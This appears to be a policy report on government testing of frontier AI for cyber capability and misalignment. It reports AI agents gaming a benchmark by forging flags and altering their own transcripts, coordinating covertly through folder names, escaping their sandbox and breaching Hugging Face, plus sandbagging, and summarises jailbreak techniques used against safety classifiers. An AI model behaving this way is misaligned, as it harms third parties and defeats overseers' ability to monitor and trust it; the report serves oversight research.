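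4. Therefore it cannot do serious harm by its own choice, and testers don't need to find out what it would choose.

The share of runs that end in harm equals the share in which a model attempts something harmful without being ordered to, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. It therefore cannot be higher than the chance of success. If a model succeeds at a break-in once in 1,000 tries, at most about one run in 1,000 will end in a break-in, even if the model tries every time. Testers can set this upper limit without knowing how often the model makes such attempts, which is harder to measure than how often they succeed.

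Weapons and cyber tests can stand in for tests of misaligned behaviour when models are weak. Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu discuss self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to outside computers and runs there independently, in *Off Target*, a March 2026 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They write that this was not a pressing concern as recently as 2025, because models lacked the hacking skill and autonomy to get out of a reasonably secure environment. A model of that period would have failed to escape whatever its inclinations.

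Even then, the limit on harm is only as reliable as the test behind it. AISI usually gives a model ten attempts at its simulated company network, and a model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of about 25%. Partial credit gives more information, since a model that never gets past the second of 32 steps is probably far from finishing. Even a low success rate matters when there are many agents. If a company launches 20,000 agents, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking out, 20 could succeed.

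A model's chance of success also depends on where it runs. Withers and colleagues list the conditions that make self-exfiltration realistic, including an internet connection and defences that have fallen behind the model's skill. A model that cannot break into a bank's network may still be able to break into that of a small firm that never changed a default password.

A model can cause some kinds of harm without hacking into anything. Developers use models to generate training data, write training code and help evaluate new models. The CNAS paper compares this to trusted insider access and warns that a misaligned model could plant a backdoor or pass its own tendencies to its successors. Because the model would be using access its developer had given it, a low score on a cyber test would offer little reassurance. A low score on a biology test would offer even less, because knowledge of viruses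 has almost nothing to do with whether a model can falsify a research result.

### Models that are too capable for the argument

Cyber tests measure how well a model can carry out an attack, but not how often it would attack without an order. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber, the highest level on the company's scale of dangerous capabilities. The newer Mythos Preview completed the attack on AISI's simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. If it succeeded equally often when acting without an order, at most 60% of runs would be harmful, a limit too high to be reassuring. The true share would be zero if the model never attacked without an order, and 18% if it did so in 30% of runs.

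The argument covers fewer models each year. Even Kimi K3, which anyone can download, has finished the same network.

Capability scores are still useful for deciding which models need a propensity test. An agency could skip that test for a model that cannot get past the first few steps of a cyber range and require it for one that sometimes completes the range. Executive Order 14409 sorts models by cyber capability, but it does not require those above its threshold to be tested for misaligned behaviour.

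### Sandbagging

The inability argument also assumes that a model does its best when testers tell it to attack. A misaligned model could deliberately lower the score that testers use to estimate how much harm it could do. If a model could break into a network in 60% of attempts but deliberately failed in nine out of ten of the attempts it could win, testers would record a success rate of 6%. They might then clear it for use on a network where it would have no reason to fail.

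Before testers can trust the score on a weapons or cyber test, they need to know whether the model tried its hardest, which is a question of propensity. The argument that these tests could stand in for tests of misaligned behaviour was attractive because it appeared to let testers avoid asking how a model chooses to behave.

Apollo Research's policy memorandum *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) includes sandbagging among the behaviours that defence and intelligence agencies should test for. It reports that models have already underperformed strategically in test environments, and warns that failing to find evidence of such behaviour does not prove its absence. AISI's failure to reliably detect planted sandbagging supports this warning.

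Sandbagging probably threatens the argument less when models are weak. To hide a skill, a model must recognise which tests matter, have some reason to do badly on them, and fail in a way that looks natural across many tasks. Testers can look for inconsistencies, such as a model writing excellent software but failing to find simple flaws in it. They can also train the model further on the tested skill, which may bring out an ability it has been withholding. Neither method guarantees a true score, and both will probably become less reliable as models improve.

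### The OpenAI test and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software vulnerability and retrieve a flag as proof. This was a capability test, run with the usual filters off. In its technical report on what followed, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

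The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Many agents stuck on such tasks looked for another way to pass. They could all reach Artifactory, the internal service that supplied their software packages, and they found that they could leave one another messages in its folder names. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

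METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models and datasets. Between 10 and 13 July, agents found users' credentials exposed on the internet, uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets, ran code on 41 of those servers and copied four private code repositories.

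OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 were perhaps 1% to 6% of the total. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly. Neither figure measures a general propensity, because the agents recruited one another and many had received impossible tasks. Together they show how much the rate of misbehaviour can depend on whether an agent meets others that are already misbehaving.

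According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined mainly because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they tended to help their peers. A few may have held back. In an extract on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one agent declined to take part after judging the uploads malicious.

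The two investigations reached different conclusions about the purpose of the attack. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues thought they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Either way, the agents were pursuing a better score, with no sign of a plan beyond it. This is a narrow kind of misalignment, but it led the agents to compromise another company.

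Testers would not have found the problem by looking at the scores. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate valid flags without doing the tasks. They hesitated to use them because they wrongly believed that the scorer also checked how an agent had obtained its flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the forged flags would have counted as successes. Because sandbagging can make a model look weaker than it is and this kind of cheating can make it look stronger, testers have to watch how a model behaves even when they only want a capability score.

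The agents could also alter the records of their work. Wijk and colleagues found altered tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, where the record showed one command and the agent had run another. The alterations they saw were small trials. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it had observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publishing theirs.

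The attack also suggests that agents working together can do more harm than a single agent's score indicates. The group reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues doubted even a long-running agent of similar ability could have reached alone. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the group. A standard test would not reveal this cooperation because it gives each agent a separate task.

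According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. In May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity knocked Artifactory offline, and responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

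Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after a separate alert about unusual activity in its systems, and told the public a day later.

OpenAI built a propensity test only after the incident. It measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the instructions and software that customers get in Codex could cut this rate by more than 99%. This is reassuring for customers, but the research runs that caused the damage used neither.

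OpenAI later found some of the evidence in its training records. One agent had copied a hidden program it was supposed to recreate and had been rewarded for it. Such rewards teach a model to repeat the behaviour, and out-of-bounds probing became more common over part of one training run used to produce the research model. A government tester who received only the finished model would not have seen this trend.

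### Breaches at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Three other developers disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. In each case the test involved Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv that evaluates AI models.

After reading OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching 141,006 runs on 23 July in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found, which involved six runs of capture-the-flag challenges that measured cyber skill. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

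The models responded differently when they found signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, found a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on each time.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
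- An unreleased research model, the newest, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company had no connection with the challenge.

A capability score could serve as a rough measure of misalignment if misalignment simply grew with capability, but in these three cases the newest model behaved best. Anthropic cautions that the cases were not a controlled comparison. OpenAI's experience also suggests that closely related models can behave differently. OpenAI says one of the models that attacked its own systems belongs to the same family as Astra but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

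Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the instructions wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. That fairly describes how the attacks began, but it fits less well with the four runs in which Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the system was real.

Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed its May incident in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Google's Gemini model guessed a password at one company and used credentials that others had left in public view. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said the model believed the sites were part of the test and stopped itself before doing further damage. Google saw no need to announce the incident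 because, in its view, its safety checks had worked as intended. Meta has disclosed little beyond saying that its model did not escape a secure test environment or carry out an advanced attack.

These break-ins did not require much skill. Apart from the malicious package, Claude relied on basic weaknesses such as weak passwords and an exposed debugging page, and Gemini's methods were just as ordinary. An agency using the inability argument would therefore have to set its threshold for harm much lower than the skill needed to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, and few current frontier models would fall below it.

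As far as the public accounts show, no government tester discovered any of these breaches. The victim, the developer's own staff and a newspaper were mainly responsible for uncovering them. In each case, testers had set out to measure what the model could do and learned by accident how it would behave when a task was hard and it had a way out.

### Proposals for government testing

Before these incidents, several groups had proposed that national-security bodies test for misalignment directly. In an October 2025 memorandum, Apollo Research asked the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, NIST and CAISI to look for scheming, in which a model pursues misaligned goals while hiding its abilities or aims. Testers would check whether a model tries to disable its oversight, copy itself to an outside system, sandbag or secretly use a forbidden tool.

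Apollo also asks for control evaluations, in which testers assume the model is misaligned and check whether the safeguards around it would contain the damage. Agencies would run both kinds of test in the laboratory first, then in realistic settings that begin with unclassified information and low stakes. They would set an acceptable failure rate in advance and could write it into prototype contracts. Apollo itself runs evaluations for scheming and stands to benefit from a larger market for them.

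Withers and colleagues want CAISI to add alignment to its work, including tests for strategic deception and covert communication. They also give a reason for defence and intelligence agencies to do their own testing. Developers train models to be honest and harmless, but national-security work can require secrecy, deception of an adversary and the authorised use of force. A developer's evidence that its model behaves well in office work may therefore reveal little about how it behaves when its work requires deception. Both papers predate NSPM-11, whose assurance standard covers some of the same issues without mentioning misalignment.

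In their CNAS paper, Withers and colleagues quote the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." They accept the urgency but argue that a lack of trust will increasingly limit how much an armed force can use its models. A commander who cannot tell whether an agent will stay within its orders has to keep it away from the networks where it would be most useful.

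The Federation of American Scientists memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging CAISI into a body called CAISI+, with an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million. It lists loss of human control among the risks researchers foresee, and the centre would test models for deception and power-seeking as well as for help with weapons.

### Objections and replies

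Critics of a wider remit can argue that tests of misaligned behaviour are not ready for official use. A single model's measured rate of such behaviour varies widely from test to test, and the model may act differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Withers and colleagues also warn that if agencies penalise models whose written reasoning reveals bad intentions, developers may train the models to stop writing those intentions down, even though the intentions may remain.

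Control evaluations avoid much of this problem because they do not depend on knowing how often a model misbehaves. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, receives the access that a misaligned model would have, such as email and code repositories, and tries to do harm without getting caught. If it fails, that supports an inability argument based on the model's surroundings. The test is reliable only if the red team is at least as resourceful as the model. OpenAI's agents used flaws in Artifactory that its developer did not know about, and an ordinary red team could have declared the same environment safe. Because the measurements are immature, government testers have good reason to avoid pass marks for now, but less reason to avoid the subject altogether, since they would learn to measure it partly by trying.

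Another objection is that developers have better access. OpenAI could search millions of training and test records, including the models' private reasoning. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises and could not run the research model that led the attack. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. But their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

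However, OpenAI did not act on its warnings in time despite its good access, and Google decided for itself that it did not need to announce its breaches. Outsiders have less to lose from bad news. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since urged developers to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the findings. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. Still, the objection suggests that government testers should work alongside developers' staff and have access to training records, since testing a finished model from outside would miss much of the evidence.

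Secrecy is a more serious problem. OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later. In late July, Irregular then told the other affected developers that they shared the problem. If OpenAI's account had been classified, Anthropic might not have looked, and the same fault might have remained in other companies' tests. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August the White House was already working with companies on secret safety measures.

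Much of this research could stay public. A test of whether an agent breaks rules to finish a coding task contains no weapons secrets, so CAISI could publish the test's methods and results, as AISI does. Agencies would need to classify only the tests that use their own networks, missions or intelligence. Private companies can keep secrets too, as Google's silence until September shows, and a public testing body would be a check on them. This argument depends on CAISI being free to publish, and recent reports suggest it is not.

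The last objection is that a wider remit could grow into a licensing regime. An agency that measures how often models misbehave will face pressure to set a maximum rate, which would become a condition for release if it had legal force. The worry has some basis, since the Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that the White House examine whether the government needs subpoena powers, a right of access to models or authority over computing power.

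But the choice of what to test does not give officials power over releases. They could turn a cyber threshold into a licence just as easily, and Executive Order 14409 rules out reading its voluntary procedure as a licensing requirement. The memo's model for subpoenas is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and issues recommendations but does not license aircraft or pilots. Congress could give a testing body similar authority to investigate serious AI incidents without any say over releases.

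Purely voluntary testing would avoid the danger of licensing, but it would have missed the summer's most important case. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so a test triggered by a planned release would not have reached it. Government testers would have learned of the model only if OpenAI had chosen to tell them.

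## Why results are classified, and how they reach developers

Government testers usually can't repair a fault they find in a model, because only the developer can retrain the model or change the filters around it. The developer's engineers therefore need enough detail about the finding to act on it, but many of them have no security clearance. How much this hinders repairs depends on why the finding is secret, and the usual reasons for secrecy fit weapons and cyber tests much better than tests of misaligned behaviour.

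### Reasons to keep a result secret

Some test results are classified because they contain weapons data. The Atomic Energy Act automatically restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, whereas most other information is classified only if an official decides that its release would harm national security. Tests for misalignment rarely need weapons data, since a tester can find out whether an agent deceives its operators by giving it an accounting task. An exception would be a model that misbehaves while doing weapons work in a nuclear laboratory, but even then the testers could often describe what it did and leave out the physics.

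Other tests find software flaws that nobody has fixed, and publishing those would help attackers. This reason for secrecy no longer applies once the maker issues a fix and users install it. A misaligned agent may also find such flaws, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Testers can withhold the details of the flaw and still report that the agent used it without permission.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains that classifying a cyber benchmark also keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. The equivalent for misalignment would be a description of how an agency monitors its own AI agents. An adversary who knew what makes a military agent ignore its orders could try to create those conditions. This is the best argument for classifying misalignment results, but it applies mainly to systems that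 agencies use themselves. It gives little reason to classify a test of an unreleased commercial model working on ordinary software.

Finally, a benchmark loses its value if models train on it. This concern applies to misalignment tests at least as strongly as to weapons tests, because a model that has read a test scenario may recognise it and behave differently. But testers can keep the scenarios private, as Scale did with its chemistry questions. This requires no security clearances, and testers can still publish their method and results and show the developer the transcripts.

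Developers also want some confidentiality. The Congressional Research Service noted that companies in the new framework may face probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming results, and that a federal store of these details could attract attackers. These concerns are reasons to protect the information that testers and developers exchange, but not to withhold results from developers.

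### From a classified test to a developer

Suppose NSA testers, working on a classified network, find that a new model can break into a type of router that military bases use. They could pass this on in several forms, including a tear-line, which is a less classified version of a secret report, written for more readers. The name comes from a line on the page. A reader could tear off the part below it, which was safe to share.

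| What the developer receives | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The full report, which cleared employees read in a secure facility | Understand the attack and its likely cause | Freedom to discuss the report with uncleared colleagues or copy it to company computers |
| A tear-line that describes the kind of request and the kind of equipment | Change the training or the filters for such requests | The exact examples, so it can't check its own repair against them |
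| A bare score, or notice that the model has passed a threshold | Delay the release or restrict who gets the model | Any indication of what to repair |
| A request to block a particular behaviour | Block it | The reason, so it can't judge whether the fix is too narrow or too broad |

The full report is the most useful form only if the cleared employees include people who can change the model. That is far from certain, because American clearances generally go only to citizens and many of Anthropic's staff were born abroad. A developer with a tear-line can send its repaired model back for another secret test, but each round would use up some of the government's access period, which Executive Order 14409 limits to 30 days.

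Under the order, agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so officials choose among these forms. Hickok presumes that participating companies will learn how their own models scored, though she adds that developers without a clearance may not. Outsiders can't check this because the framework is unpublished.

Suppose that during the same test the agent left its assigned network and searched a neighbouring one. If the NSA told the developer only that this happened in 8% of runs, the engineers would not know where to look for the cause. In AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, adding one sentence to the instructions prevented most of the worst attacks. To find a cause like that, engineers need the instructions, the agent's tools and a record of what it did, and preferably a way to rerun the test. Misalignment results therefore lose more than most when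 officials reduce them to a score, and officials usually have less reason to do so. The agency could replace the military network in the record with an invented one and send the developer nearly everything else.

### How secret nuclear knowledge became a filter

The best-documented case of secret expertise reaching a developer concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024, the NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether it could help people develop weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot later included the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

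After a year of this testing, the agency and the company started to build a defence. According to Anthropic, they worked as follows:

1. NNSA staff drew on their red-teaming to write a list of indicators that separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that let them give it to Anthropic.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or benign.
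3. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate test prompts, some concerning and some benign.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly, Anthropic revised it, and they repeated the cycle.

The list of indicators worked as a tear-line, letting Anthropic's engineers build a filter without learning the weapons physics that made an indicator suspicious. Because the prompts were invented, Anthropic also did not have to hand its customers' conversations to a nuclear-weapons agency. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* reported that there were more than 300 prompts.

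In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out that the classifier labelled the other 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign. These figures are consistent only if about 73% of the prompts were concerning. With 300 prompts, that would mean about 11 misses among 219 concerning prompts, and only about 81 benign prompts. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 81 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%.

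The false-alarm rate matters because real attempts to build a weapon are rare. Suppose 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and 10 of them are such attempts. The classifier would catch nine or ten. If it flagged 1% of the innocent conversations, a rate the test can't rule out, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms. A flag is therefore a reason to look again, but it doesn't establish that a user means harm.

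Later use confirmed this. When Anthropic deployed the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. An automated system that summarises several flagged conversations together then identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught concerning prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. Anthropic judged that the classifier performed well on real traffic but did not publish a detection rate for that traffic, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations it missed.

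The arrangement also left Anthropic dependent on the NNSA. The company could measure whether its classifier followed the list, but not whether the list was complete. The published figures also did not cover how much Claude's answers would have helped a bomb-maker, which the secret red-teaming was meant to find out. The NNSA shared enough to build a filter against misuse, but did not share its judgment of the model itself.

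### Fixes from unclassified testing

CAISI and UK AISI have sent results to developers more directly. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of work on its constitutional classifiers, the filters that detect and stop jailbreaks. The two institutes attacked several versions of the classifiers, including those on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

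The testers got past early versions by disguising harmful requests, breaking them into harmless-looking pieces and falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. They also found universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses, but it redesigned its safeguards in response to one of the universal jailbreaks, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones.

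Anthropic gave the testers versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with documents on how the safeguards worked and which requests they should block. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores during their attacks, so they knew when they were close to succeeding. In critical phases the two sides talked every day. Anthropic's engineers could examine and reproduce a successful attack to find the general weakness behind it, which is much harder to do from a list of indicators or a score.

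OpenAI received the same kind of help in July 2025, when it fixed the two flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent. To protect users, CAISI only had to keep the finding confidential until the fix was in place, not classify it.

The speed of this route also matters because the balance between attack and defence shifts quickly. Ben Hayum's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (CNAS, 2026) reports that by January 2026 one of Anthropic's defences had withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. In February, UK AISI developed a stronger automated attack, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. If clearing a finding for release to a developer takes weeks, the developer may already have replaced the safeguards it describes, or others may have discovered the same attack.

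The accounts of successful cooperation come mainly from the companies, which chose what to describe and benefit from appearing cooperative. They don't reveal how many findings remained unresolved or how often a developer disagreed with a tester. Even so, they show that a government body can give a developer's engineers detailed, unclassified results on dangerous subjects, at least when the results concern a product's defences and not the design of a weapon.

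### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the government took a much more drastic step against a model and, according to the developer, barely explained why. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with filters that blocked many requests about hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model and fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work. Both were offline by 12 June.

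Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) pieced together the sequence from unnamed sources. On the evening of Thursday, 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the newest model, according to an administration official. The government then told Anthropic to take the models down within 90 minutes because of a national-security threat. A source at the company said the government gave no details.

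The order came at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter did not specify the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The letter barred foreign nationals from using the two models, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff, but it did not literally order the suspension that the Congressional Research Service described. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

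The Commerce Department used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for something. Lawfare explained that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public comment that a new regulation usually requires. According to Just Security, the department had sent them fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Applying one to a chatbot raised the new legal question of whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. The Harvard Law Review described that question as unsettled. The public could read the letter only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

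As far as the public record shows, the assessment behind the order came from Amazon, not from a government test. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and provides cloud services to government agencies. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried on the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

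Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but outsiders supported it. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask. CyberScoop reported that she and dozens of other security experts signed an open letter calling for the model's return.

A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, also blamed the company for refusing to fix the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Officials may have had evidence from the other companies that called, but nobody has published what those companies told them. The public evidence supports a small gap in the safeguards much better than an emergency.

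On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless programming work. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testing centre thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had prompted the order. CAISI's own account of the tests is not public.

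For later models, Anthropic also promised to give government partners earlier access to the models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with the testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes the commerce secretary's letter telling Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) reports a public post in which the secretary wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" fits poorly with a voluntary system, and Trump had signed an order ruling out mandatory licensing four weeks earlier.

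The public accounts of the review concern misuse, specifically whether a person could get past the filters. None mentions a test of what the model did without being asked. Less than four weeks after the government lifted the controls, during AISI's July runs, Mythos 5 pressed a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, though no one had asked it to.

The episode led to two proposals for describing findings more precisely. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale that would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Hayum suggests a similar scale for the government, and wants CAISI and the NSA to routinely reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models before officials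 decide how to respond. No public account mentions such a comparison being made before the 12 June order.

A shared scale for jailbreak severity could also help with classified results. Officials could tell a developer that a jailbreak scored high for breadth and low for ease of use without revealing the prompts. But developers would have a say in how Anthropic's version of the scale defines severity, and they have an interest in mild ratings. An agency would therefore need to do the scoring itself.

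### The Pentagon's designation and the fear of secret judgments

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department when the Fable order was issued. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit to sabotage military systems. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that this followed failed contract talks and that Anthropic sued. According to Fortune (2026), Hegseth rejected the company's petition to change the designation in June, when the court case was still unresolved.

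The designation grew out of the dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance and, as far as outsiders know, did not depend on a secret test. Both sides knew what they were arguing about. Lawfare called the designation legally dubious but thought the export order had at least a plausible legal framework. The order was also harder to contest on the facts, because the government kept its reasons private.

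Critics suspected that the two disputes were connected. Senator Mark Warner asked whether objective security concerns or something else had driven the export order. Sacks denied any link, and an administration official told Axios that other companies' models had not reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why the order covered only Anthropic. Neither side's claim can be checked without the full evidence. Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. OpenAI agreed but objected to making this process the long-term default.

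Anthropic could defend itself because Amazon's report was not classified. It ran the same prompts on other models, published the comparison and showed the report to an outside expert. If the order had been based on a classified NSA score, the company could not have done any of this, and its lawyers might not have learned what the test measured. The department that labelled Anthropic a risk also contains the NSA, which decides when a model's hacking ability is too great. There is no evidence that the NSA has used its tests against a company, but a company with an unfavourable score would have trouble telling whether the judgment was sound, mistaken or hostile.

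Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued just before the order that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes his conditions: an outside assessment, a limit to four kinds of risk, and protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The four risks include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so his proposal would cover misalignment, which Executive Order 14409 does not. The export order arguably met the first condition, since Amazon is an outside party. It did much less to protect Anthropic from an arbitrary decision, because the company received no written findings to answer.

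### Independent assessors for the NSA's tests

The 2026 order adds to the problem by giving one agency several jobs. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Iris Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the agency has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. The order is ambiguous about who decides whether a model meets the standard, but Hickok reads it the same way as Liu.

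There are practical arguments for having one agency set the threshold and run the test. Few people have the clearances and the skill to write such tests, and an agency that wrote a threshold will probably apply it faster than one that has to interpret it. But the agency could change the number of attempts or the token budget from one company to the next, deliberately or by accident, and outsiders would not notice.

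Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research and development centres, which work for the government under long-term contracts. She names MITRE's national security centre, the computing centre of the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, so they could run classified tests without starting from scratch. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services.

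This would remove one conflict of interest, because the centres don't need OpenAI's business. Liu counts their existing relationships with the testing agencies as an advantage, but the centres do need the Defense Department's business, and one might hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold makes no sense. Independence would be stronger if another department chose the assessor, or if the assessor also reported to someone outside the Pentagon. Liu accepts that an assessor would take time and resources, and the 30-day limit leaves little time to spare.

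An outside assessor could confirm a model's score, but its report would be classified too, so the developer would still learn only what the agencies chose to share. To reduce this problem, the agencies could ask the assessor to write a tear-line for every unfavourable result, giving the test conditions and the kind of weakness it found. The developer could then fix or dispute a finding from an organisation that had not set the threshold.

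## What lawmakers, regulators and the public can learn from the results

Lawmakers, regulators and the public cannot test an unreleased model themselves, so they depend on what the testing bodies publish and what officials hand over when asked. Both became scarcer in the United States during 2026. A developer that doubts a secret finding can at least test its own model, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

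### The halt to CAISI's public reports

Before June, the public could read American government testers' findings in CAISI's reports, most of which covered Chinese models. Both parties valued these reports. In a letter of 26 June (U.S. Senate, 2026), Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote that the centre's findings on flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses and researchers avoid unsafe Chinese products. He was responding to reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing, and he asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible".

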